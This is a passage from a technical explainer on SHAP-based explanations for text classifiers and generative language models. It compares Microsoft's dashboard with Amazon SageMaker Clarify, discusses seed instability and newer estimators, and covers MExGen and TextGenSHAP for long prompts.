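|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice" | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| "returned" | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

"Invoice" has twice the average effect of "returned", yet the code ranks it lower. Listing the classes in the opposite order would reverse the ranking. With two classes whose probabilities add up to one, the error doesn't change the ranking, because it reduces every word's result by a quarter. With nine classes, the code divides the first score by 387,420,489, which nearly removes that class from the view. A viewer can avoid the problem by selecting a single class.

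### Scores from Amazon SageMaker Clarify

Clarify leaves more of the choices to the person who sets it up. AWS's *ClarifyTextConfig* requires them to specify the language and choose tokens, sentences or paragraphs as the features. Clarify uses KernelSHAP as its estimator, and AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig* requires a baseline for it. The number of samples is optional, as is a seed, which gives the random number generator a fixed starting value so that the result is repeatable.

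KernelSHAP samples coalitions, builds the altered text for each one and records the model's output. It then fits one score per feature so that, across the sampled coalitions, the baseline plus the scores of the features present is as close as possible to the recorded output. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight, and the baseline plus all the scores must exactly equal the model's output for the complete text.

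The "not good" example shows how KernelSHAP produces Shapley values. It finds two scores that add up to −2, the model's output for the phrase, and are as close as possible to −1 and 3, its outputs for "not" and "good" alone. These scores are −3 and +1, the same as the Shapley values. Each differs from the word's own output by 2 because the two words interact.

Clarify removes a feature by replacing it with text from the baseline. *TextConfig*, a help page for an R-language version of Amazon's tools, describes a chunk's SHAP value as how much replacing the chunk affects the prediction. That description is closer to leave-one-out, which gives "good" in "not good" a score with the opposite sign to its SHAP value.

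The baseline can contain several records, and AWS's *ClarifyShapBaselineConfig* warns that their number affects how long a request takes. KernelSHAP fills the gaps in each sampled coalition with every baseline record in turn, so 200 samples need 200 altered texts with one record and 2,000 with ten. For text, the baseline's content matters at least as much. Hiding "like this" with mask tokens earlier gave different results from hiding it with dots. Clarify at least makes the user choose a replacement, so the choice is recorded and others can question it.

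Choosing larger features makes the calculation much easier. A review of eight sentences has only 256 coalitions of sentences, however many tokens it contains, so software can run them all and get exact Shapley values for that baseline. The scores are less detailed, however, and grouping words can change how credit is divided, even when the values are exact. In the example where any two of "funny", "clever" and "moving" make a review positive, each word gets 1/3. If the first two words are in one sentence and "moving" is in the next, the first sentence gets 1 and the second gets 0.

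Clarify can explain a running model's predictions on request or compute explanations in a batch job. According to Tutorials Dojo, a cloud computing training site, the batch jobs save HTML reports, JSON data files and plots to Amazon's online storage. These files have no slider for trying another baseline, and readers need the configuration to know how Clarify produced the scores.

| | Microsoft's text dashboard | Amazon SageMaker Clarify |
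|---|---|---|
| Estimator | SHAP's hierarchical text explainer | KernelSHAP |
| Feature | Word or token | Token, sentence or paragraph |
| Baseline | No setting in the dashboard guide | The user must supply it |
| Number of samples | No setting in the dashboard guide | Optional setting |
| Time of calculation | In advance, for up to 5,000 texts | On request or in a batch job |
| Result | Interactive screen | Scores, reports and plots |

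### How local scores become a ranking

Both products can also summarise scores over many texts. Microsoft's collection tab shows the most important words in descending order, and the older guide says they are aggregated across all documents and classes. Neither guide gives the formula for this. *SHAPConfig*, another help page for the R version of Amazon's tools, lists three methods: the mean absolute score, the median and the mean of the squared scores.

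The usual summary is the mean absolute score, which ignores whether each score is positive or negative. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) call the resulting rankings "makeshift" because SHAP was designed for single predictions. Lundberg, who created SHAP, co-wrote the paper, which gives the criticism some credibility. They studied models that use tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for words.

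Suppose a sentiment model reads two film reviews. The word "not" scores +0.4 in the first, which calls the film "not bad at all", and −0.4 in the second, which calls it "not good". The scores cancel out, as with "but" in SHAP's demonstration, so their mean is 0, while the mean absolute score is 0.4. A reader can't tell from either number that the word's effect depends on the words around it.

The words "superb" and "Marlow" also show how much a single column can hide. "Superb" appears in both reviews, but "Marlow", a director's name, appears only in the first and counts as 0 in the second.

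| Word | First review | Second review | Mean | Mean absolute score | Mean square | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| "superb" | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| "Marlow" | +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

The mean absolute score is the same for all three words, although they behave differently. The range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores, is one of the additional statistics that Okeson and colleagues recommend. It separates "superb" from the other two, and together with the mean it separates all three. But a viewer can't tell from the range alone why the scores for "not" vary so widely. The neighbouring words may have changed its effect, or one of the scores may be a poor estimate. The viewer has to open both reviews to look for the cause.

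The chart can also hide rare words that strongly affect a few predictions. If "Marlow" scores +0.8 in 10 reviews out of 5,000 and counts as 0 in the rest, its mean absolute score is 0.0016. If "the" scores only 0.02 but appears in 4,000 reviews, its mean is 0.016, ten times as high. "Marlow" could decide the prediction for all ten reviews that mention it and still not appear on the chart. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who all used such rankings in their work, though some had noticed this weakness. Averaging only over the reviews that contain a word would put "Marlow" far above "the", which is better for finding hidden faults.

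Rankings also require features that recur. Reviews often share words but rarely whole sentences, so ranking sentences would do little more than list the highest local scores.

### Finding a suspicious word

Despite these weaknesses, a dashboard can reveal faults that overall accuracy would miss. Suppose most of the training reviews mentioning Marlow were positive, and the model learned to treat the name as praise. Or suppose many positive reviews came from a website that puts three asterisks before every review, and the model learned to rely on the asterisks. Someone reading the reviews might not question the name or the asterisks, but a bright highlight on either is odd enough to prompt a closer look.

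Microsoft's dashboard makes this search easier because a user can group texts by predicted label, true label or type of error. Opening the negative reviews that the model wrongly labeled positive would probably reveal "Marlow" much sooner than the ranking for all 5,000. If a user chooses sentences as the features in Clarify, it scores the sentence containing the name but doesn't score the name separately.

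The highlight alone doesn't prove that the name changed the label. The user can test this directly by replacing "Marlow" with several other names and seeing whether the label changes, which takes only a few model runs. Microsoft's dashboard for tabular data includes a tool for such what-if tests, but the default components of the text dashboard do not, so the user has to run the test separately.

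Microsoft's dashboard also has an error-analysis view with its own list of feature importances, which is easy to mistake for SHAP scores. The list ranks properties of texts, such as the number of positive words, by how strongly they are associated with the model's mistakes. A property can therefore rank high even if the model's output doesn't depend on it.

The guides to Microsoft's dashboard don't describe any display of sampling error or interactions between words. If one word scores 0.05 and another 0.04, the dashboard ranks the first higher, although another sample of coalitions might reverse the order. AWS's seed setting makes the order repeatable but no more accurate. A user who suspects that two words affect the prediction jointly can test this by removing each separately and then both.

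Microsoft lists completing a regulatory audit among the uses of its interpretability tools, but names no regulator that accepts SHAP scores as an explanation. To repeat the calculation, an auditor would need more than a screenshot. They would need the exact model version, the baseline and the feature type, plus the number of samples and the seed if the estimator samples at random. To check a ranking, they would also need the rule that combined the scores.

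## The same prediction explained twice with different random seeds

SageMaker Clarify gives the same scores on every run if the user fixes the seed. With a different seed, KernelSHAP samples different coalitions, so the scores can change even though the text, model and baseline stay the same. The SHAP library's Partition explainer uses no random sampling, so its scores don't vary with the seed, but they do depend on how its tree groups the words. Estimators that sample coalitions need no tree, and their scores approach the exact Shapley values as the sample grows, but the sample may have to be very large before two runs produce the same list of important words.

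### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows Shapley's procedure, in which players arrive in random order. The software shuffles the tokens, starts from the baseline and restores the tokens one at a time in that order, running the model after each step. It credits each token with the change in output when that token is restored. It then repeats this with new shuffles and averages the changes for each token.

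An estimate from a single order can be far from the Shapley value. In "not good", the word "good" contributes +3 if it is added before "not" and −1 if it is added after, while its Shapley value is +1. An average over m random orders is typically off by about 2/√m, which is 0.4 for 25 orders and 0.2 for 100, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

The changes along any one order always add up to the difference between the baseline and the full output. A force plot built from a single order would therefore add up to that difference whether it showed "good" at +3 or −1.

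Adding n tokens one at a time in a given order produces n + 1 texts to run through the model, from the baseline to the complete input. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, therefore counts L(N + 1) runs for L orders of N parts. Software that stores the outputs for the baseline and the full text saves two runs on every order after the first. For a review of 100 tokens, 25 orders take about 2,500 runs.

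### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's regression chooses the scores φ₁, …, φₙ that make

Σ w(S) × ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )²

as small as possible. The outer sum runs over coalitions S, leaving out the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The scores must also satisfy efficiency:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅)

The weight of a coalition is

w(S) = 1 / ( C × |S| × (n − |S|) )

where C is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. In a text of 20 words, a coalition of one word weighs about 48,600 times as much as a coalition of ten. The ten-word coalitions are far more numerous, but even all 184,756 of them together have only about a fifth of the weight of the 20 single words. The smallest and largest coalitions are useful because they show what one word does alone, or what its removal does to an otherwise complete text.

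If the regression includes every coalition, it returns the exact Shapley values. In practice, the software fits the scores to a sample that favours the heavily weighted coalitions. This can go wrong in the example where any two of "funny", "clever" and "moving" make a review positive. Suppose the software samples some of the two-word coalitions, each together with the single word it leaves out.

| Two-word coalitions in the sample | Score of "funny" | Score of "clever" | Score of "moving" |
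|---|---|---|---|
| funny + clever, funny + moving | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| funny + clever, clever + moving | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| funny + moving, clever + moving | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In each of the first three rows, the scores are wrong even though they add up correctly and match every sampled output exactly. Which word gets all the credit depends on the seed. Three words have only eight coalitions, so real software would run them all, but it can't run every coalition for a long review. With 25 sampled coalitions and 100 tokens, the regression has fewer equations than unknown scores.

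### Two classifiers and five seeds

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much explanations of real text vary with the random seed. They explained two classifiers from the BERT family. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other judges sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. For each classifier, they took 500 texts, ran every estimator with five seeds and compared the resulting token rankings. They used Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, and replaced missing tokens with the padding token.

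The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between runs, which is 1 when two runs rank the tokens identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It also gives the average number of tokens that appear in the top five of both runs.

| Estimator and samples | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared top five | MNLI: seconds per text |
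|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.04 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.39 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.48 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.07 |

According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work typically used about 25, 200 or 2,000 samples for KernelSHAP. With 200 samples, a dashboard that highlighted the five most important tokens in a Yelp review would replace about four of them when the seed changed. With 8,000 samples, it would still replace more than one.

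The correlations alone make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for a dashboard user, because most tokens in a review have little effect and it hardly matters whether "the" ranks above "a". The top-five counts avoid this objection, but they are also poor. They also need to be corrected for text length, because short texts produce more overlap by chance. Two random rankings of 25 tokens share one of their top five on average, so the 0.97 for MNLI with 25 samples may be no better than chance.

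Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable and write that reaching that level usually takes thousands of runs, or roughly 33 seconds per text. On Yelp, the 33-second setting reached only 0.37.

Stability was much worse at 20 tokens than for very short texts, and it generally kept falling as texts got longer. A longer text has more scores to estimate from the same number of runs. Yang and colleagues add that a single word or short phrase can decide a label, so the result depends heavily on which coalitions happen to include it.

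They also found that two sets of scores can have a small squared difference even when their rankings disagree. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 25 samples had an average squared difference of 0.00, to two decimal places, but a correlation of only 0.04. This would happen if all the scores were close to zero. A developer who tests only the size of the differences could approve a dashboard that highlights different words each time it runs.

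These results come from two small classifiers and one library, and hardware and models have changed since. A faster model can process a large sample in less time, but it doesn't reduce the sample size the estimator needs. Evaluating 8,000 coalitions would take 20 to 50 seconds per text at the speed Delaunay measured for decision models in 2026.

### What counts as one sample

On Yelp, 25 samples of permutation sampling gave a higher correlation than 8,000 samples of KernelSHAP. The sample counts are misleading because each sample in permutation sampling is a full ordering of the tokens, which needs about one model run per token, while a KernelSHAP sample needs only one run.

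Permutation sampling has an advantage for full rankings. A token that never changes the output gets exactly zero in every order, whereas the KernelSHAP regression can give it part of the error from other tokens. This probably helps in a long review with many unimportant tokens. But for the top five tokens, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was more stable on both datasets and took about a third less time. On MNLI, it also did slightly better on every ranking measure, although Yang and colleagues call permutation sampling the most stable of their estimators.

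Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that explaining a Yelp review with KernelSHAP takes about 183 seconds, but their results list that time for permutation sampling and 123 seconds for the slowest KernelSHAP setting. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reprints both the sentence and the results, so it isn't new evidence.

### A second model that predicts the scores

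Yang and colleagues proposed doing most of the computation in advance. They computed scores for many texts with 25-order permutation sampling, then trained a second BERT model to predict those scores from the text. This is called amortized estimation because it spreads the computation for the training scores over all later explanations. The second model processes a new review in one pass and outputs a score for every token in under 50 milliseconds, compared with 3.47 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

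To judge accuracy, they compared the predicted scores with those from permutation sampling, since exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute. The correlation on Yelp was 0.61, higher than for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples (0.51) but lower than with 8,000 (0.70). On MNLI it was only 0.42, higher than for KernelSHAP with 200 samples (0.35) but lower than with 2,000 (0.60). They also masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. In this test, the predicted scores did better than 200-sample KernelSHAP and worse than the slower methods.

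The time saved by amortized estimation depends on how many texts someone wants to explain. Yang and colleagues report good results with about 5,000 training reviews. Computing the scores for those reviews takes about 255 hours on one processor, at 183.72 seconds each. In the same time, KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples could explain about 27,500 reviews. Amortized estimation therefore suits a company that explains every decision of one stable classifier much better than an auditor who wants to examine 50 decisions. If the company replaces its classifier, it needs new training scores, because the amortized model would still predict scores for the old one.

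The second model always gives the same scores for the same text, but they can still be wrong. A program that scored each token by its position in the sentence would be just as repeatable. Much of the randomness also now comes from training. When Yang and colleagues retrained the second model on the same data with new seeds, the correlation between the versions was 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. When they trained each version on a different random tenth of the data, the correlation fell to 0.40 and 0.45.

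Training may average out some random error in the reference scores, but it can't remove consistent error. If padding tokens have an unusual effect on the classifier, the second model learns to reproduce it. Its training also doesn't force the scores to add up to the change in output.

A more serious weakness is that the second model can miss rare words. It learns which words usually matter, and a suspicious name like "Marlow", found in only ten of 5,000 reviews, gives it little to learn from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a few random orders for each new text. Two extra orders raised the correlation on Yelp from 0.61 to 0.64, and five raised it to 0.71. Five orders without the second model gave 0.69, so the second model adds little once the software runs the classifier that often.

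### Getting more from each run

Later work has mostly tried to choose better coalitions or make better use of their outputs. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which gives every coalition size the same chance of being drawn, whereas KernelSHAP draws very small and very large ones more often. Musco and Witter proved that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of model runs needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of features.

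In this proof, accuracy means how well the scores fit the coalition values. The resulting limit on error in the scores themselves is looser when features interact strongly, as words often do, because then no set of individual feature scores fits those values well.

On eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which was far better than plain KernelSHAP. On a dataset about adult incomes, with ten runs per feature, the average relative squared error was 0.060 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the library's version and 0.004 for Leverage SHAP. Yang and colleagues describe drawing each coalition independently, as the plain version does, so their results may overstate the instability of a well-built KernelSHAP, though we can't tell by how much from tabular data.

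Much of the improvement comes from paired sampling, which runs the model on each sampled coalition and also on its complement, the features that the coalition leaves out. The "not good" example shows why this helps. The score of "not" is half the sum of two differences:

½ × [ ( v(not good) − v(∅) ) + ( v(not) − v(good) ) ] = ½ × ( −2 − 4 ) = −3

The model's outputs for "not" alone and for its complement, "good" alone, affect the scores only through their difference. If both outputs were 5 points higher, neither score would change. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values always depend only on such differences, and that pairing separates these differences from the irrelevant part of the outputs.

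Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a regression that also fits every interaction between two features. With enough samples, paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact for any model whose features interact only two at a time. Pairing didn't help with "funny", "clever" and "moving" because that rule contains a three-way interaction. PolySHAP can include such interactions in the regression, but this adds more unknowns to estimate. A related method, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the interactions that affect Shapley values most, then fits only those.

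The tests of these methods include one text task, in which a small language model evaluates 14-token excerpts from film reviews. Fourteen tokens form only 16,384 coalitions, so the researchers could compute the exact Shapley values and measure the error directly. The table shows results from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues with 1,440 model runs per excerpt. The last column is the square root of the middle one, which puts the error on the same scale as the scores.

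| Estimator | Mean squared error | Typical error per token |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.025 |
| PolySHAP with three-way interactions | 0.000080 | 0.009 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.009 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.007 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.006 |

RegressionMSR, an earlier method that fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and then corrects for their errors, did best here, but OddSHAP did better on average across all eight tasks, most of them tabular. Permutation sampling came last of these five when every method had the same number of runs. Its good results in 2023 were therefore due in large part to the uncounted runs within each sample.

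These results are encouraging for short texts. But 1,440 runs cover almost 9% of all coalitions of 14 tokens, and at about 100 runs per token, the science-fiction review would need 13,000. The 2023 study found the worst instability in long texts, so a 14-token test can't show whether the newer methods fix it.

### Choosing the next coalition

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter et al., 2026) chooses coalitions as it goes instead of fixing the sampling scheme in advance. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outputs of untested coalitions from those of similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the pair of coalitions predicted to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

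Across the tasks Rundel and colleagues pooled, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error for any number of runs. Its lead was less clear on text. On a 14-token film-review task, its average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 runs and 1.7 with 8,192, which is half of all possible coalitions.

Choosing coalitions also takes time. With 8,192 model runs, choosing and fitting took about 15 minutes on the larger tasks. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if one model run takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG is faster if a run takes 0.1 seconds or more. The BERT classifier in the 2023 study took about 0.017 seconds per run, close to the range where OddSHAP, the simpler method, is faster. A large language model is more likely to be slow enough that choosing coalitions carefully saves time overall.

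### Error bars for scores

A dashboard could show the sampling error. With permutation sampling this needs no extra model runs, because the software already has a separate contribution for every order. It can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of a token's contributions by the square root of the number of orders. For "good" in "not good", 25 orders give a standard error of about 0.4, so the dashboard could show a score near +1 with a range of roughly 0.8 (two standard errors) on either side.

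Error bars for individual words aren't enough to tell whether one word outranks another, because the errors are correlated. The scores for "good" and "not" have a fixed sum, so if "good" comes out 0.4 too high, "not" must come out 0.4 too low. If each score has a standard error of 0.4, the standard error of their difference is therefore 0.8. Treating the errors as independent would give about 0.57 and too much confidence in the ranking. ShapleyOG estimates the uncertainty of all the scores jointly, so its estimates can be used for this comparison.

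ShapleyOG's error bars depend on the assumptions of its Gaussian process. In their main experiments, Rundel and colleagues measured the scores' accuracy and the computing time, but not how often the error bars contained the exact value. A developer could check this on short texts by computing the exact values from all the coalitions.

An error bar of this kind reflects only the uncertainty from coalitions that the software didn't run. A different baseline or masking rule changes the exact Shapley value, so the new value can lie far outside a very narrow error bar. Random variation in the model's answers is a separate source of error.

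If the software doesn't show error bars, a user can run the explanation several times with different seeds and see which words are highlighted every time. Disagreement between runs is a clear sign that the sample is too small, but agreement between two runs is only weak evidence that it is large enough, since both may have missed the same important coalition.

### When rewording changes the scores

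Scores can also change because somebody edits the text, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from the effect of the seed. A larger sample reduces the differences between seeds, but it doesn't remove a difference between "The film is not good" and "The film is bad", because these are two inputs with their own Shapley values. The model may respond to them differently even if a person reads them the same way.

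*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) offers a way to distinguish the effect of the random seed from other changes in an explanation. Its experiment uses a model that predicts income from tabular data, such as a person's age. It replaces exact ages with a few representative values and leaves the model unchanged. The paper first measures how much the score for age varies when the same explainer runs again on the original data. If replacing the ages changes the score by no more than this "noise floor", the change could be due to the seed alone.

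KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six versions of the experiment. In the median case, the change was between 2.4 and 59 times as large as the floor. For LIME, another method that fits a simple model to altered inputs, the change exceeded the noise floor in only two versions. Without the repeated runs, a researcher could have blamed the new age groups for LIME's random variation.

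The same check works for text. Suppose the score for "dull" typically differs by 0.05 between seeds. If it changes by 0.04 after an edit elsewhere in the review, the edit may have had no effect on it. If it changes by 0.30, the seed is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the model's output for both versions can then help explain the change. If the output changed a lot, the scores must add up to a different total, which is a good reason for them to differ. If the output stayed the same, the edit may have changed how the model responds to the partial texts that SHAP uses, without changing its prediction for the complete review. In the income experiment, SHAP scores changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same in between 45% and 94% of cases.

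## Explaining generated answers

SHAP can divide a sentiment classifier's probability among the words of a review, but a chatbot returns text, so someone must first choose a number to represent that text. Prompts are also much longer than film reviews. A question-answering system may process thousands of tokens of retrieved documents, and each run is slow because the model generates its answer one token at a time. Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers even if the SHAP estimator's seed is fixed.

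### Turning an answer into a number

One way to get a number is to keep the model's original answer and measure how probable it remains after the software removes parts of the prompt. The model writes nothing new. The software gives it the altered prompt followed by the original answer, and records the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the logarithms of these probabilities:

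S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered prompt and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. In the MExGen method, a scalarizer is any function that turns an output into a number. For a one-token answer, the formula gives the log-probability that an explainer would use for a classifier.

The SHAP library scores the input separately for each token of the answer, and the user picks which token to explain. Additivity, which hardly matters on a classifier's dashboard, is useful here because adding up a passage's scores for all the answer tokens gives the passage's score for the whole answer.

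Many commercial services return text without probabilities, so the software has to generate a new answer for each coalition and compare it with the original. It can compare the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or match the answers token by token, as BERTScore does. It can also use a second model to estimate how probable the original answer is given the new one, or to check whether one answer implies the other.

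The choice determines what the scores explain. Suppose someone asks whether a clinic is open next Monday, a public holiday. The prompt also contains the rule "The clinic closes on public holidays" and the instruction "Answer in a full sentence." The table shows what a model might answer with and without them.

| Included with the question | Answer | Share of the original answer's words | Same verdict as the original? |
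|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and instruction | "No, the clinic is closed on Monday." | 7/7 | 1 |
| Rule only | "No." | 1/7 | 1 |
| Instruction only | "Yes, the clinic is open on Monday." | 5/7 | 0 |
| Neither | "Yes." | 0 | 0 |

If the value function is the share of words, the Shapley values are 0.21 for the rule and 0.79 for the instruction, and they explain the wording of the answer. If the value function is the verdict, they are 1 and 0, and they explain the decision. Similarity measures used in practice are more refined than a word count, but they can still rate "the clinic is open" as close to "the clinic is closed".

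The log-probability of the fixed answer reflects both the model's decision and its wording. Without the rule, "No" becomes unlikely, but the software then supplies "No, the clinic is" and measures the probability of "closed", which is now easy to guess. Nearly all of the drop in log-probability therefore comes from the first token, and averaging dilutes it. If the probability of "No" drops from 90% to 1%, its natural logarithm drops by 4.5, but the average over seven tokens drops by only about 0.64. Explaining the first token alone is a better way to find out why the model said no.

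*Text to Text Explanation*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, uses a small model to summarise a news article in a sentence that begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies". The notebook first explains the word "New" using the model's own log-odds. The passage with the highest value, +1.057, is "succeeding deposed David Pickering following governing body elections", which makes sense because it describes how Davies got the job.

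The notebook then treats the model as a service that returns only text, and approximates the log-odds with a text-similarity model. In this second run, the top passage, at +0.332, is about three players who joined a Paris club. The two halves of that passage had a combined score of +0.014 in the first run. The second run also sets its own replacement for removed text, three dots, so the switch to approximated log-odds may not account for the whole difference. A user would see a sensible explanation in one run and a baffling one in the other, for the same word of the same summary.

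Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how closely scalarizers agree. On one-sentence news summaries, the rank correlation between scores based on log-probability and those based only on text was 0.43 to 0.58. Text-only scalarizers correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95. The researchers recommend log-probability when it is available, because the passages it ranked highest also mattered by the other measures. Among text-only scalarizers, BERTScore gave the rankings closest to those from log-probability on the summaries.

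### From sentences to words

MExGen handles long prompts by scoring large pieces first. A language parser splits the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, and the user can exclude parts such as the question. The software scores the sentences and splits only the few with the highest scores into phrases or words. It then scores these smaller pieces together with the remaining whole sentences.

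For a document of 32 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out needs 641 runs to score every word. If the software scores the sentences first and splits only the highest-scoring one, it needs 33 runs for the first round and 51 for the second, a total of 84.

The saving depends on splitting the right sentences. MExGen chooses those with the most positive scores, so it doesn't split a sentence that strongly lowers the probability of the answer. For larger models, it may also fail to split two sentences that state the same fact, because the researchers chose sentences using leave-one-out, which can rank both low.

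MExGen can calculate the scores with leave-one-out, L-SHAP or C-LIME. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over coalitions in which only its near neighbours are missing, and C-LIME fits a linear regression to prompts with at most two or three units removed. All three methods keep most of the prompt in place, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. None guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between baseline and output.

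### What the machine tests and the survey found

To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original answer. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for four of their eight combinations of dataset and model. A larger area means the method found text with a larger effect on the output. The rows use different scalarizers, so only numbers within a row are comparable. The Partition explainer had at least as many model runs as the other methods.

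| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP's Partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries (XSum), DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD), Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

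The Partition explainer did best only on the combination in the third row, but the test favors the other methods. It removes a small part of the text and leaves the rest, which is very close to what leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP measure. The Partition explainer also measures what happens when half the text is missing. The results are good evidence that MExGen finds the passages whose removal would change an answer, but not that it divides credit better. For finding those passages, leave-one-out came within a few percent of the more elaborate methods and took the least computation.

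The researchers also asked two models, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Granite 3.3 8B, to rank the parts of an article by importance to the summary they had just written. MExGen's rankings did better in every comparison. With log-probability as the scalarizer, Granite's own ranking scored 9.5 on the short summaries, against about 19 for MExGen. DeepSeek-V3, tested with a text-only scalarizer, came much closer, scoring 13.5 on the longer summaries against 14.1 for C-LIME. The larger model's narrower gap suggests that newer models may rank their sources better still, and that MExGen may not keep its lead.

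In the human evaluation, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company compared pairs of coloured articles and chose the one that better explained how the model had produced its summary. They preferred BERTScore to log-probability by 57% to 35%, although log-probability had been the better all-round choice in the automated tests. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, though the two methods had performed almost identically in those tests. They showed no significant preference between C-LIME and the Partition explainer, even though the automated test had clearly separated the two (13.6 against 9.4) on DistilBART, the model used in the survey.

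On these comparisons, the survey results mostly do not align with the automated evaluation, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the two align. The participants saw only the article, the summary and the colours, so they could judge how plausible an explanation looked but could not check whether it was faithful. The researchers acknowledge that the survey measures perception.

### How TextGenSHAP made long prompts affordable

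*TextGenSHAP*, an earlier method, also works from large pieces of text to small ones. It explains a model's answers to questions such as "Who got the first Nobel prize in physics?" after the model has read ten retrieved passages. It scores the passages, then the sentences in the important passages, then the words in the important sentences, using Owen values for nested groups. It uses a threshold of 10% or 30% to determine which passages and sentences are important.

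TextGenSHAP treats each piece of text as a voter that helps elect the model's answer. Tracking the probabilities of a few fixed labels isn't enough, because a model missing most of its prompt may give an answer that wasn't listed in advance. If the model always writes its most likely answer, a passage's score is the probability that adding it changes the elected answer when passages are added in random order.

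These scores need not add up to 100%. Suppose one passage names Wilhelm Röntgen, the correct answer, and another mentions Ernest Lawrence, a later winner. If the Lawrence passage arrives first, the model answers "Lawrence", then switches to "Röntgen" when the other passage arrives, so both passages change the answer. If the Röntgen passage arrives first, the Lawrence passage changes nothing. The Röntgen passage therefore scores 100% and the Lawrence passage 50%. In the paper's illustration, the passage naming Röntgen scores 100% and one mentioning Lawrence scores 28%, so with a threshold of 30% the software doesn't examine the Lawrence passage further.

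TextGenSHAP also uses a technique called speculative decoding to save time when the model writes its answers, without changing the answers. A language model normally needs one pass for each token it writes. But altered versions of the same prompt often lead to the same few answers, so the software stores every answer generated so far in a tree. "Marie Curie" and "Marie Sklodowska Curie", for example, share a first branch. For each new altered prompt, the model checks the whole tree in a single pass. If its most likely answer is already there, the software is finished with that prompt. Otherwise the model writes the answer token by token, and the software adds it to the tree.

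The benchmark used T5-XXL, a Google language model, with ten documents, 100 random orders and a single A100 graphics processor. Scoring every token directly took 20.3 hours for one explanation.

| Thresholds for passages and sentences | Levels only | Levels and stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 4.76 hours | 4.19 hours |
| 30% and 10% | 2.09 hours | 1.57 hours |
| 30% and 30% | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours |

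Most of the saving on this model came from not splitting unimportant text. Stored answers helped far more on the smaller T5-large, where they cut the time from 2.27 hours to 34.5 minutes with both thresholds at 10%. The strictest thresholds are the fastest because the software examines the least text, so part of the speed comes from giving up detail. A passage that scores 29% might contain one decisive word that the software never tests.

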